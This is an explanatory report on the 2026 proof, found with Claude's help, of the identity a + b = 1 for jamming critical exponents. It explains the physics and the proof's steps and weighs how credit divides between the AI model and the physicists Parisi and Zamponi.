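# Credit and discovery in the 2026 AI-assisted jamming proof

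## The jamming problem and the 2026 paper

Jamming is the transition at which a disordered collection of particles becomes rigid without forming a crystal. Grains, foams and simulated hard spheres all jam. In 2014, five physicists noticed that two of the numbers describing the transition obey a simple identity, a + b = 1, but they could not prove it. In June 2026, two of the five, Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, posted a proof they had obtained with Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic. Judging what the proof achieved, and who deserves credit for what, requires understanding the earlier physics.

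### Spheres in a box

In Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi describes jamming using a box of tennis balls that float without weight or friction. When the box holds only a few balls, they have room to bounce about like the molecules of a gas. If more balls are added, or the balls are inflated, each one hits its neighbours sooner. At a critical density, the balls hold one another in place. If they have had time to settle into a regular pattern, like stacked oranges, they lock as a crystal. Fast compression leaves no time for that, so they lock in a disordered arrangement.

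A jammed packing of frictionless spheres has just enough contacts to stay rigid. In d dimensions, each sphere can move in d independent directions, and each contact blocks one motion. Since two spheres share every contact, blocking all motion takes an average of 2d contacts per sphere, which is six in ordinary space and four for discs on a table. Physicists call such a packing isostatic. If one contact opens, the packing gains exactly one way to move.

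The density at which the box locks depends on how the experimenter prepared the packing, but the behaviour close to the transition does not, as Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Glass and Jamming Transitions*. Critical exponents describe this behaviour. Each one gives the power with which a quantity grows or vanishes near the transition.

Two such exponents describe the packing at the moment it jams. Many spheres almost touch, and the density of neighbours at a small gap h from contact grows as h^(−α) as h shrinks. Among spheres that do touch, few press on each other weakly, and the share of contacts carrying a small force F falls as F^θ as F shrinks. The theoretical values are about 0.413 for α and 0.423 for θ, so neighbours are nearly seven times denser at a gap a hundred times smaller, and contacts are about seven times rarer at a force a hundred times weaker. A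 third exponent, κ, describes the approach to jamming. As the pressure p of the moving spheres rises without limit, the mean square distance each sphere can still rattle shrinks as p^(−κ), with κ about 1.416. That exponent would be 2 in a crystal and 1 in an ordinary glass.

### The 2014 theory and its three exponents

These values come from the 2014 theory, in which Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan, Parisi, Pierfrancesco Urbani and Zamponi solved the hard-sphere problem in infinite dimension. The full derivation is in *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension III* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2013), a preprint published in a journal the following year.

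"Infinite dimension" means that the number of independent directions in space grows without limit in the calculation. The problem can be solved in this limit because each sphere has so many neighbours that an average can replace their separate pushes. "Full replica symmetry breaking" describes the arrangements in which the spheres can get stuck. Close to jamming, these arrangements fall into groups, the groups into larger groups, and so on through infinitely many levels. Parisi devised the method around 1980 for disordered magnets. *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2014), a shorter account of the theory, describes the result as a landscape of fractal basins.

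The infinite-dimensional exponents also seem to hold in ordinary space. In *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations*, Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2014) built about a hundred jammed packings of discs on a computer, and similar numbers of packings of spheres in three and four dimensions, with up to 16,384 particles each. At first, the exponent for the weak forces changed with the dimension. The variation came from particles with one contact more than the number of dimensions, which can buckle back and forth between their neighbours without disturbing the rest of the packing. Once the researchers separated out the forces on those particles, the remaining forces agreed with the infinite-dimensional exponent in two, three and four dimensions.

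The letters a, b and c belong to the inside of the calculation. Its central object is a rescaled probability distribution of a variable h, whose positive values correspond to gaps between spheres and whose negative values correspond to forces. The distribution also depends on a second variable, y, which labels the levels of the hierarchy and runs to infinity at jamming. For large y it has three parts:

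- on the force side, a peak whose height grows as y^c and whose width shrinks as y^(−c);
- around h = 0, a narrower strip whose width shrinks as y^(−b), where the height is of order y^a;
- on the gap side, a curve that no longer depends on y.

The physical exponents follow from the requirement that neighbouring parts join. At the gap edge of the strip, the distribution behaves as y^a (h y^b)^(−α). For this to meet a curve that does not depend on y, the powers of y must cancel, so a − bα = 0 and α = a/b. The same reasoning at the force edge gives θ = (c − a)/(b − c), while κ is 1 + c. Zamponi told Live Science, in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI*, that a and b dictate how the distributions of forces and small gaps scale. They do so through these formulas, and neither is itself the gap exponent or the force exponent.

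| Exponent | What it governs | Value in the 2014 theory |
|---|---|---|
| a | height of the strip between forces and gaps | 0.29213 |
| b | narrowing of that strip | 0.70787 |
| c | growth of the peak on the force side | 0.41574 |
| α = a/b | abundance of small gaps | 0.41269 |
| θ = (c − a)/(b − c) | scarcity of weak forces | 0.42311 |
| κ = 1 + c | shrinking of each sphere's room to rattle | 1.41574 |

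Two equations relate a, b and c. The five physicists derived the first, b = (1 + c)/2, on paper. Inside the strip, the distribution both spreads out and drifts as y changes, and only this value of b keeps the two effects in proportion, so that neither dominates.

The physicists found the second relation, a + b = 1, numerically. For a given c, the equation for the strip has a solution with the right behaviour at both edges for only one value of a, which they located by numerical search. A separate condition then fixed c. This procedure does not require a and b to add up to 1, and for most values of c they do not. In a simplified version of the equations that Charbonneau and colleagues solved first, c = 0.4 gives a sum of about 0.991 and c = 0.5 a sum of about 1.139. But at the value of c fixed by the full theory, the sum was 1 to every digit they could compute. In their conclusions, they wrote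 that they "were not able to prove" the relation.

### Why the identity mattered

Physicists already had the exponents to five digits. The missing proof mattered because Matthieu Wyart, then at New York University and now at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had reached the same result from quite different premises. His argument does not use infinite dimension or a hierarchy of states. In *Stability at Random Close Packing* (2012), Wyart takes an isostatic packing of N spheres under pressure and asks what happens when two touching spheres move apart by a small distance s while all the other contacts stay closed.

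At first the packing swells by an amount proportional to s times the force F in the contact, but a second effect, proportional to N s², shrinks it. Once the distance s exceeds order F/N (with F in units of the average force and distance in units of the sphere's diameter), the shrinking is larger than the swelling. Unless two other spheres that were almost touching collide earlier and block the motion, the packing can then fall into a denser arrangement, which means it was not stable to begin with.

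The weakest contact is the most dangerous one. Among N spheres its force is of order N^(−1/(1+θ)), so the critical distance is of order N^(−(2+θ)/(1+θ)). The smallest gap in the packing, which decides when a blocking collision comes, is of order N^(−1/(1−α)). Stability requires the gap to be the smaller of the two, and comparing the powers of N gives

α ≥ 1/(2 + θ).

In words, a packing with many weak contacts needs many nearly touching spheres to hold it.

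This bound becomes an equation only if packings are marginally stable, meaning that they sit on the edge of instability. Wyart had reason to expect this, because opening one weak contact in a packing that violates the bound sets off an avalanche of rearrangements. The avalanches stop once the bound holds, which should leave the packing close to that edge. The measurements available in 2012 fitted this picture, though he wrote that more accurate ones were needed. He and his collaborators, including Edan Lerner and Eric DeGiuli, later obtained a relation for the third exponent as well, κ = 2 − 2/(3 + θ).

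The exponents of the 2014 theory satisfy both relations because a + b = 1. Substituting a = 1 − b and c = 2b − 1 into the formula for θ gives θ = (3b − 2)/(1 − b). Then 2 + θ = b/(1 − b) = b/a, which is 1/α, as Wyart's relation requires. Also, 3 + θ = 1/(1 − b), so 2 − 2/(3 + θ) = 2b = 1 + c, which is κ. Without a proof of a + b = 1, the evidence that the two theories agreed was only numerical.

Marginal stability in the 2014 theory is a property of the hierarchy of possible arrangements, whereas Wyart's version concerns a network of touching spheres in real space. One of the quantities that measure the hierarchy's resistance to small disturbances is exactly zero, and this condition fixes c. A proof of the identity from the equations of the 2014 theory would therefore show that Wyart's relations follow from this more abstract kind of marginal stability.

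Parisi and Zamponi (2026) set out to supply that link in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*. They describe their result as the equivalence of the two notions within the infinite-dimensional theory, which slightly overstates it. They prove that the two notions lead to the same critical exponents. Their argument runs only from the hierarchy to Wyart's relations, and they list the converse as an open problem. It also takes the scaling equations of the 2014 theory as given. Still, the proof needed much less than expected. Zamponi told Live Science that he and his colleagues had thought they would need "entirely new physical concepts" to join the two approaches, and a decade passed without any.

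### The paper and its authors

Parisi and Zamponi work at the Sapienza University of Rome. Parisi received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on disorder and fluctuations in physical systems, of which replica symmetry breaking is a central part. He had the idea of giving the old problem to an AI. According to Physics World, the problem suited an AI because it had a clear conjecture and a known numerical answer, and the two chose Claude for its strength in coding and mathematics. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

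Claude is a large language model, a neural network with very many adjustable parameters that generates text piece by piece. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They train current models further on examples and ratings of good responses, and by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and computer programs. In reinforcement learning, a correct result earns a reward that makes the steps leading to it more likely in future.

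The preprint appeared on 2 June 2026. In the abstract, the two physicists credit the proof to "interaction with Claude" and say that they verified it. They also deposited the full text of their conversations with the model on Zenodo, a public research repository. On 8 June the Italian newspaper Il Foglio ran a column about the preprint, *L'AI dimostra un teorema. Ma è il matematico a spiegare perché funziona* ("AI proves a theorem, but it is the mathematician who explains why it works"; Bucci, 2026). The Journal of Statistical Mechanics, which had printed the 2014 theory, published the paper on 1 July.

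Il Foglio's headline credits the machine with the proof and humans with the explanation. Whether that is right depends on who explained the identity, and on whether a proof that a reader can follow line by line already explains it. Who understood the result is a separate question, because someone can check every line of an argument and still not see why the result had to be true. The paper names two authors, both human, and thanks three former colleagues. Claude appears in the abstract and the text but not in the list of authors. That leaves open who is an author of the proof. It is also unclear who made the discovery, since five people saw the identity in 2014, Wyart had reached its physical consequences by another route, and the argument that finally proved it came out of a conversation with a language model.

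## How the proof works

The identity a + b = 1 concerns the narrow strip around h = 0, where the distribution passes from forces to gaps. Inside that strip, the 2014 theory reduces to two differential equations, one of which contains a as an unknown constant. The proof combines the equations into one relation between three integrals, without solving either equation. It then uses marginal stability to remove two of the integrals, which leaves (1 − a − b)K = 0, where K is the remaining integral. Finally, it must show that K is not zero.

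### The two equations

Let t be the position inside the strip, defined as h times y^b, divided by a constant, so that the strip's width in t stays fixed as y grows. Negative t is the force side and positive t is the gap side.

The first unknown function, J(t), comes from the interaction between spheres. Hard spheres obey a sharp rule: two of them either overlap, which is forbidden, or they do not. Averaging over the deeper levels of the hierarchy softens this rule, and J describes the correction inside the strip. It falls from 1 far out on the force side to 0 far out on the gap side, and it satisfies

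(c/2) J″ = J − θ(−t) − [b − c θ(−t)] t J′ + (c²/4)(J′)².

Primes denote derivatives with respect to t. The step function θ(−t) equals 1 for negative t and 0 for positive t, and is unrelated to the force exponent θ. The equation is nonlinear because it contains the square of J′. Since b = (1 + c)/2, c is the only free parameter.

The other unknown, p₁(t), is the profile of the distribution across the strip. The full distribution there is y^a p₁(t), and p₁ satisfies

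(c/2) p₁″ = [a − c θ(−t)] p₁ + [b − c θ(−t)] t p₁′ − (c²/2)(p₁J′)′.

This equation is linear in p₁, and it has solutions with the right behaviour at both ends only for particular values of the constant a, called eigenvalues. The solution must grow as |t|^θ on the force side and fall as t^(−α) on the gap side, so that the strip joins its neighbours. It must also be positive, because it comes from a probability. For each c, only one value of a meets these requirements.

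The same group of terms occurs in both equations. Collecting it under one letter,

w = (c²/2) J′ − [b − c θ(−t)] t,

shortens the equation for p₁ to

(c/2) p₁″ = −(w p₁)′ − (b − a) p₁.

### The function f

The proof works with a third function, built from J:

f = θ(−t) + (c/2) J″.

The function f is the curvature of the softened interaction, up to a sign. It tends to 1 on the force side and to 0 on the gap side, so it is a smoothed version of the step. At t = 0 the step drops by 1 while J″ jumps up by 2/c, and the two jumps cancel, so f is continuous there. Parisi and Zamponi show that its first two derivatives are also continuous there, and that f approaches its limits as fast as the tails of a bell curve decay. Charbonneau and colleagues had already written out both f and 1 − f in full, without naming them, in the condition that fixes c.

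What they had not written down is an equation for f alone. Moving the step function to the left of the equation for J gives

f = J − [b − c θ(−t)] t J′ + (c²/4)(J′)².

The next move is to differentiate this twice, separately on each side of t = 0, and to replace (c/2)J″ by f − θ(−t) wherever it appears. Because 2b = 1 + c, the terms without a derivative of f add up to

c [2θ(−t) − 1][f − θ(−t)] + c [f − θ(−t)]² = −c f(1 − f) + c [θ(−t) − θ(−t)²].

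A step function takes only the values 0 and 1, and each of these is its own square. So θ² = θ, the last bracket vanishes, and the equation becomes

(c/2) f″ = w f′ − c f(1 − f).

The same w appears here as in the equation for p₁, and the product f(1 − f) has appeared without anyone putting it in.

### Integrating against a test function

A test function is a freely chosen function by which one multiplies an equation before integrating it. A simpler problem shows what this can achieve. Suppose p″ = −λp between 0 and π, with p equal to zero at both ends and λ unknown. Multiply by sin t and integrate. Integration by parts, done twice, moves the derivatives from p onto sin t, whose second derivative is −sin t, and the result is

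(λ − 1) ∫ p sin t dt = 0.

If p is positive between the ends, the integral is positive, so λ must be 1. This argument doesn't require solving for p. If p can change sign, however, λ may not be 1. For example, sin 2t also solves the problem, with λ = 4, and makes the integral zero.

Applied to p₁ with a test function ξ, the procedure gives

∫ p₁ [(c/2) ξ″ − w ξ′ + (b − a) ξ] dt = 0,

with the integral running over all t. This holds for every smooth ξ that dies away quickly at both ends, since p₁ grows no faster than a power of t. Most choices of ξ are useless, however, because they leave w in the integral, and w contains the unknown J′.

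### The test-function step

Now choose ξ = f(1 − f). Its derivatives are

ξ′ = (1 − 2f) f′ and ξ″ = (1 − 2f) f″ − 2(f′)².

Substituting the equation for f into ξ″ gives

(c/2) ξ″ = (1 − 2f) w f′ − c(1 − 2f) f(1 − f) − c(f′)².

The term −wξ′ in the integral equals −(1 − 2f) w f′, which cancels the first term on the right. Since w has one part with J′ and another with t, Parisi and Zamponi count this as two cancellations. Everything that depended explicitly on J or on the step function has now gone, and what is left is

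∫ p₁ [(b − a − c) f(1 − f) + 2c f²(1 − f) − c(f′)²] dt = 0.

Three integrals are involved:

- K = ∫ p₁ f(1 − f) dt
- N = ∫ p₁ f²(1 − f) dt
- D = ∫ p₁ (f′)² dt

Because 2b = 1 + c, the combination b − c equals 1 − b. The relation is therefore

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b) K.

This is the algebraic core of the proof. It holds for every c between 0 and 1 and for any solution p₁ that behaves as required at both ends, even if p₁ changes sign.

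The problem largely determines the choice of f(1 − f). If ξ is any function of f, the terms in w cancel in the same way. The function must vanish where f = 0 and where f = 1 so that ξ dies away at both ends. Its second derivative with respect to f must be constant for the integral D to come out with a constant in front. Only multiples of f(1 − f) meet both conditions. It is harder to see beforehand that a function of f is worth trying at all, and that the leftover terms will then match a condition known from 2014.

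### What marginal stability adds

That condition is D = 2N. It comes from the vanishing quantity that makes the hierarchy marginally stable. That quantity, the replicon eigenvalue, is one of the eigenvalues of a matrix of second derivatives of the entropy that the theory optimises. In terms of the distribution P and the softened interaction φ (with primes now denoting derivatives with respect to h), a zero replicon means that

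∫ e^h P (φ″)² dh

has the same value, fixed by the density, at every level y of the hierarchy. The same equation, taken in the limit of large y, gives the average of 2d contacts per sphere.

A quantity that does not change with y has zero derivative with respect to y. That derivative is a ratio of two new integrals, and at large y only the strip contributes to either. There φ″ is −f, so one integral becomes D and the other N. The powers of y cancel because b = (1 + c)/2, which leaves D = 2N, the equation that fixed c in 2014. The five physicists noted that the replicon is zero only when the hierarchy is continuous, not in any approximation with a finite number of levels. The proof thus depends on full replica symmetry breaking.

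With D = 2N, the left side of the algebraic identity is zero:

(1 − a − b) K = 0.

If K is not zero, a + b = 1. Conversely, because c is positive, a + b = 1 implies D = 2N. So inside the strip, the identity between the exponents is equivalent to the marginal-stability condition, provided K ≠ 0. This explains the 2014 numerical finding that a and b add up to 1 at the physical value of c but not at most other values.

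Parisi and Zamponi also report an older numerical check, previously unpublished, in which a + b = 1 still held when p₁ was replaced by a solution that changes sign once. This is unsurprising, because the algebraic identity does not use the sign of p₁. They expect K to be nonzero for such solutions too, but prove it only for the positive solution.

### The same algebra in another model

The argument does not depend on spheres. Zamponi told Physics World that an artificial neural network has its own jamming transition, at which it has too much data to sort without error and begins to make mistakes. The simplest case is the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that must satisfy many random constraints. In *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017), Franz, Parisi and colleagues studied the regime in which the perceptron's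 solutions fall into separate clusters. They found the same exponents there, with κ = 1.41574, and showed that the equations for the strip coincide with those for hard spheres.

Their version of the first equation uses a function M(t) that describes the softened interaction as a whole, where J describes only a correction to the sharp rule:

M − tM′ = M″ + 2[(κ − 1)/κ] M(1 − M′).

This version contains no step function. The slope M′ takes the place of f, and differentiating once produces M′(1 − M′) directly. With this product as the test function, the same calculation gives a = 1 − κ/2, which is a + b = 1 in different notation. So the property θ² = θ, which Parisi and Zamponi stress, is a consequence of splitting the interaction into a sharp part and a correction. The essential step in both versions is the cancellation of w. Franz and colleagues reached the identity without a test function,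 by matching two approximate solutions on the jammed side of the transition.

### The positivity step

It remains to show that K = ∫ p₁ f(1 − f) dt is not zero. The factor p₁ is positive everywhere. It cannot be negative, and if it were zero at some point, its slope would also be zero there. A linear equation of this type would then force p₁ to be zero everywhere.

The factor f(1 − f) is positive when f is between 0 and 1 and negative when f is below 0 or above 1. If f went outside that range, positive and negative stretches could cancel, as they do for sin 2t in the simpler problem. If f stays within the range, the integrand is never negative. Because f is continuous, it must also pass through every value between 1 and 0 as it goes from one side to the other, so the integrand is strictly positive on at least one interval and K is positive. The computed solution does stay between 0 and 1.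 A physicist might accept that as sufficient, but the proof would then rest on a computation.

Half of the bound follows from a maximum principle, an argument that looks only at the highest or lowest point of a solution. Suppose f rose above 1. Since it tends to 1 and 0 at the two ends, it would have a highest point, where f′ = 0 and f″ cannot be positive. At that point the equation for f reduces to

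(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f),

and with f above 1 the right side is positive. That is a contradiction, so f ≤ 1.

The mirror-image argument fails to rule out f dipping below 0. At the lowest point of such a dip, f″ cannot be negative, and the reduced equation again makes it positive, so there is no contradiction.

Parisi and Zamponi go further and state that the equation for J has a discrete family of solutions, and that f becomes negative somewhere in all but one of them. They give neither a proof nor an example. Charbonneau and colleagues had written that the solution is unique for each c, and Franz and colleagues wrote the same of the perceptron. If the solution were unique, the computed one would be the only candidate and the danger would be hypothetical. The 2026 proof is safer because it does not rely on uniqueness.

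To exclude negative values, the proof leaves the strip and goes back to the equation from which the strip came. In the full theory, the softened interaction depends on both h and y. The calculation starts at the deepest level of the hierarchy, where y is largest and the hard-sphere rule is still sharp, and works towards smaller y. The counterpart of f in this larger setting is

F(y, h) = θ(−h) − γ(y) ĵ″(y, h),

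where ĵ is the full function that reduces to J in the strip, up to a factor, and γ(y) encodes how far spheres move at each level. Inside the strip, F becomes f. Let τ measure progress from the deepest level, and write |γ̇| for the rate at which γ changes with y. Then

∂F/∂τ = (|γ̇|/2y) F″ + |γ̇| [ĵ′ − h θ(−h)/γ] F′ + (|γ̇|/γ) F(1 − F).

The last term again takes this form because θ² = θ.

Biologists know this kind of equation as the Fisher-KPP equation, after Ronald Fisher, who used it in 1937 to model the spread of an advantageous gene, and Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov, who analysed it the same year. If F is the size of a population as a fraction of what the land can feed, the F″ term spreads the population out by diffusion, the F′ term carries it along, and F(1 − F) makes it grow until the land is full. A population that starts between zero and this limit stays between them.

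At the start, F = θ(−h), so its values are 0 and 1. To become negative, F would first have to reach 0 from above at some point. At that point its slope and the growth term are both zero, and diffusion can only raise it. The same reasoning at F = 1 gives the upper bound. This argument depends on F starting between 0 and 1. The equation for the strip has no starting values; it describes only the final shape, and a shape with a dip can satisfy it. If F stays between 0 and 1 throughout the flow and becomes f in the strip, then 0 ≤ f ≤ 1, K is positive, and a + b = 1.

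### Checking the numbers

The values published in 2014 allow a direct check. Charbonneau and colleagues estimated the error at less than one unit in the last digit.

| Relation | From the published values | Should equal |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.29213 + 0.70787 = 1.00000 | 1 |
| (1 + c)/2 | 1.41574/2 = 0.70787 | b = 0.70787 |
| (1 − c)/2 | 0.58426/2 = 0.29213 | a = 0.29213 |
| 1/(2 + θ) | 1/2.42311 = 0.41269 | α = 0.41269 |
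| 2 − 2/(3 + θ) | 2 − 2/3.42311 = 1.41574 | κ = 1.41574 |

Recomputing θ = (c − a)/(b − c) from the rounded a, b and c gives 0.42313 instead of the published 0.42311. The difference is harmless because it comes from rounding in the fifth digit, magnified by dividing by the small number b − c.

Only the third line of the table is a real test. The second was guaranteed to hold because the physicists computed b from c. The first repeats the third in another form, and the last two follow from the third by algebra. The table is also a check on the statement, not on the proof, since these digits first suggested the identity.

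The proof reduces three unknowns to one, because a and b now both follow from c. It does not give the values of the exponents, since c still has to be found numerically. The exponent for weak forces was tested on computer-generated jammed packings. For the 2014 paper, the five physicists tested κ by simulating 8,000 hard spheres in three, four, six and eight dimensions. κ came out close to 3/2 in every case, but their predicted value of 1.416 fit the data better than 3/2.

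### What the proof assumes

Parisi and Zamponi are explicit about their starting point. They take the following from the 2014 theory:

- the hierarchy of states near jamming exists and has a unique form;
- near jamming, a single strip joins the force side to the gap side, and the equations for J and p₁ hold inside it;
- b = (1 + c)/2;
- the replicon eigenvalue is zero at every level, which gives D = 2N.

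The last two assumptions follow by calculation if the first two hold. Charbonneau and colleagues first conjectured that the strip exists, based partly on numerical solutions and partly on "physical intuition". They then solved the full equations on a computer, with 100 levels of hierarchy and y up to 10,000, and found excellent agreement with the assumed form, which is good evidence for it but not a derivation.

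Parisi and Zamponi say that rigorously constructing the hierarchy and deriving the strip are open problems. The positivity step has a third gap. The flow keeps F between 0 and 1 at every level, but the conclusion about f requires F to settle into the assumed shape as y grows, which they have not proved. They only sketch the argument for the bounds on F and refer to textbooks for the standard refinements. The argument also assumes that F is smooth at h = 0. They check this only for f, but the same calculation works for F.

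Closing the first gap would probably take a lot of work. The best-understood case of full replica symmetry breaking is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, a disordered magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. The mathematician Michel Talagrand's proof of Parisi's formula for the model appeared only in 2006. Work on the model continues, and *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on whether full replica symmetry breaking exists there at low temperature. Parisi and Zamponi cite this literature as an example of what hard spheres would need.

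The result is therefore a conditional theorem of mathematical physics. Given functions J and p₁ with the stated properties, a reader who has taken a calculus course can check the derivation of c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K line by line. The positivity step is rigorous enough for a physics paper but somewhat less rigorous than a mathematics journal would require. The equations rest on the replica method and numerical evidence. The preprint reports no formal verification, in which a computer checks every step in a language such as Lean. The algebra would be easy to verify this way, but a verified proof about hard spheres would first need the construction that Parisi and Zamponi leave open.

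## Which steps came from Claude and which from the physicists

Claude found the test function behind the proof's algebraic core soon after the physicists asked for a proof. Its first argument for the positivity step was wrong, and by one account Parisi had the idea that fixed the step.

The fullest record of the work is the transcript of the conversations with Claude, which Parisi and Zamponi deposited on Zenodo. The paper summarises the conversations in two paragraphs, and Zamponi has described them to reporters. The Chinese technology site 36Kr published a more detailed but second-hand account, which is this report's only source for which physicist made which correction.

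### From numerics to a proof

Avico (2026), in *Due fisici e un'intelligenza artificiale hanno risolto un problema matematico decennale*, reports that the two physicists returned to the problem as an ideal test for new AI models.

Parisi and Zamponi asked for a proof only at the end. They write that Claude first had to study the equations numerically and write a C++ program to solve them. The program had to repeat the 2014 search for a and c, because adding a and b tests the conjecture only at the value of c where D = 2N. Physics World reports that Claude reproduced the group's results from a decade earlier.

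This stage was meant to verify the identity to high precision before anyone looked for a proof, because if the sum differed from 1 even in the tenth digit, the identity would be false. The numerical work also gave Claude most of the ingredients for a proof. D and N contain f and 1 − f, so both expressions were almost certainly in the conversation before the physicists asked why the identity holds. Besides the statement a + b = 1, Claude had the equations, the marginal-stability condition and working code that could test a guess.

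The request for a proof came next, which Zamponi paraphrased for Physics World as "If a + b = 1, can you prove why?" The whole conversation took 40 prompts, according to the paper. Live Science presents this as the number needed for a publishable solution, but the 40 include the numerical work, so the proof itself took fewer. The count is also a poor measure of how much guidance the physicists gave, because a prompt can be a single word of encouragement or a page of physics.

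Lee (2026), in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*, quotes a press statement in which Zamponi calls Claude's first idea "essentially correct" and recalls that it came quickly. Parisi sent Zamponi Claude's output, and Zamponi told Live Science that he saw at once that the core idea was right. He presumably meant the test-function step, since the paper calls the use of a well-chosen test function "the crucial idea" and the rest of the algebra follows from it. No account credits either physicist with the choice of f(1 − f).

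### The corrections

The press statement also mentions errors that took the authors several rounds of verification and revision to correct. Zamponi told Physics World that they were minor. 36Kr gives more detail, reporting that he found a sign error in the argument that f cannot fall below zero.

The maximum principle gives no contradiction at the lower bound, but a reversed sign makes it appear to give one. The mistaken argument is more convincing because the same reasoning does work for the upper bound. The published paper still reflects this episode in a short subsection that explains why the argument fails for the lower bound.

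According to 36Kr, Parisi then recast the question and proposed going back to the full theory's flow equation, which tracks the softened interaction through every level of the hierarchy. Claude turned this proposal into the finished positivity step by deriving an equation for the extended function F, matching it to the Fisher-KPP form and applying a standard comparison argument.

Parisi's suggestion contributed to the mathematics as well as the presentation. If the strip equation has further solutions in which f becomes negative, as the paper states, then excluding them required going beyond that equation. Parisi was well placed to see this because he had helped derive the flow equation in 2014 and knew that the strip equation was only its limiting form. Claude could in principle have seen it too, because the 2014 paper gives the relation between the two equations.

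The physicists used Sonnet 4.6 to refine some minor steps. They asked Claude to write up the proof, then checked the draft, edited it for accuracy and readability, and cut passages they found obscure and unnecessary. The preprint still describes the change in f from 1 to 0 as "monotone", meaning that f never increases along the way, but does not prove this. The omission does not affect the argument, which requires only that f be continuous.

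| Part of the work | Claude | The physicists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, stability condition and conjecture | none | the five authors of the 2014 theory | Parisi and Zamponi |
| Choice of problem and decision to use an AI | none | Parisi proposed asking an AI | Physics World |
| C++ program and numerical check | Opus 4.7 wrote the program | set the task | Parisi and Zamponi |
| Test-function step | Opus 4.7 found it | asked for a proof, then checked it | Parisi and Zamponi |
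| First argument for f ≥ 0 | produced it, with a sign error | Zamponi found the error | 36Kr |
| Return to the flow equation | turned the proposal into an argument | Parisi proposed it | 36Kr |
| Minor refinements | Sonnet 4.6 | directed the work | Parisi and Zamponi |
| Written proof | wrote the draft | checked, cut and edited it | Parisi and Zamponi |

### "Essentially derived the proof by itself"

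The paper states that Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself, with minimal supervision from us". It adds that the physicists pointed out inconsistencies in an early version and that the model corrected them by itself.

The paper's account of the algebraic core fits everything else on record. The physicists supplied the problem and its background, and Claude supplied the argument. The account of the positivity step fits less well. If 36Kr describes the exchange correctly, the paper gives Claude slightly too much credit for this step and Parisi too little, because telling Claude to abandon one equation and work from another supplied part of the method rather than just pointing out an inconsistency.

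The word "essentially" may account for the difference, since many theoretical physicists would regard the proof as finished once the algebra worked and the computer showed f staying between 0 and 1. But the paper does not treat the proof that K is not zero as a formality, and calls it "the only tricky point". "Minimal supervision" is easier to defend, because one suggestion, even a well-aimed one, is very little supervision.

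Parisi's later public comments emphasised the human contribution more. Zazoom's *Giorgio Parisi risolve un rompicapo fisico decennale con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an item on an Italian news aggregator, relays a report on his interview with the newspaper la Repubblica. In the report's headline, he says that the AI had the idea but he steered it. The same page lists a stronger headline from Il Fatto Quotidiano, that Claude would never have succeeded without days of instruction and guidance. It is unclear from the headline whose judgement that is.

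Much of the disagreement comes from what people count as guidance. Days of instruction would include the numerical phase, in which the physicists taught the model their problem, and they could do that without contributing a line to the proof. Parisi's own description, that an idea came from the AI and the steering came from him, matches the 36Kr account better than the paper's sentence does.

### What "decisive" can mean

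It is tempting to settle the matter by asking who took the decisive step. The answer depends on which of these a person has in mind:

- the step nobody else had found (novelty)
- the step without which the proof fails (necessity)
- the step that was hardest to find (difficulty)

The test-function step has the best claim to novelty. Multiplying an equation by a test function is a routine technique, but nobody had tried f(1 − f) on this equation. Parisi and Zamponi write that they "have not even tried to use this approach". But Franz and colleagues had derived the equivalent relation for the perceptron in 2017 in a different way, so the new part was the method. Zamponi also told Live Science that a pure mathematician working full time on such equations might have spotted the solution.

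The positivity step is new in a weaker sense. The Fisher-KPP equation dates from 1937, and the comparison argument is in textbooks. Nobody had applied them to this problem before, but there had been no proof that needed them. The choice of problem was not new, because the conjecture had been in print since 2014. Parisi's contribution was the decision to give it to a language model.

Necessity is a much less selective test of which steps were decisive. The test function is needed to relate the integrals. Without the positivity step, the argument stops at (1 − a − b)K = 0 and has to rely on a computed curve to show that K is not zero. The conversation would not have happened without the choice of problem. But the proof also needs the condition D = 2N, which five people worked out in 2014, and the equation b = (1 + c)/2. By this test, Charbonneau, Kurchan and Urbani took decisive steps too.

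A step can also be necessary to this proof but not to every proof of the result, and the perceptron derivation gives some reason to think that other proofs exist. Even if a step was necessary, its contributor may not have been. Another physicist might have caught the sign error, and another model might have found the test function.

Difficulty is an imperfect measure of each contribution because it depends on who is searching. Claude quickly found the test-function step, which five experts had missed for a decade. But Claude initially failed to establish the lower bound on f, and according to 36Kr, Parisi saw a way around the problem.

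The physicists' ten years of failure reflect how unpromising the simple approach looked, and are weak evidence of how hard it was to carry out. They were looking for a deep, direct relationship between p₁ and J, and Zamponi told Physics World that they had expected something like a hidden symmetry. They overlooked the simple approach partly because its success is, in the paper's words, "hard to see due to the many algebraic cancellations". Nobody can tell that the unwanted terms will cancel until they have done the calculation. Trying an unpromising calculation with a model takes almost no effort.

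On balance, the test-function step, which came from Claude, deserves to be called the discovery. It is the only candidate that does well on novelty and necessity and was also hard for the people who had worked longest on the problem. Claude and the physicists share credit for the complete proof, because the version with the sign error did not prove the identity.

### Claude's account of its own method

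According to 36Kr, Claude said it worked backwards from the desired conclusion. Mathematicians often do this, asking what would produce the relation they want and then writing the argument out in the forward direction.

The algebra makes the description plausible. The form of D and the conditions at both ends leave only multiples of f(1 − f), so someone who already suspected that the identity is tied to D = 2N could derive the test function in a few lines.

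However, the explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that it is accurate, because anyone who already has the answer can see this neat path to it. A model that had tried several functions, or recalled a similar trick from its training data, could generate the same explanation afterwards.

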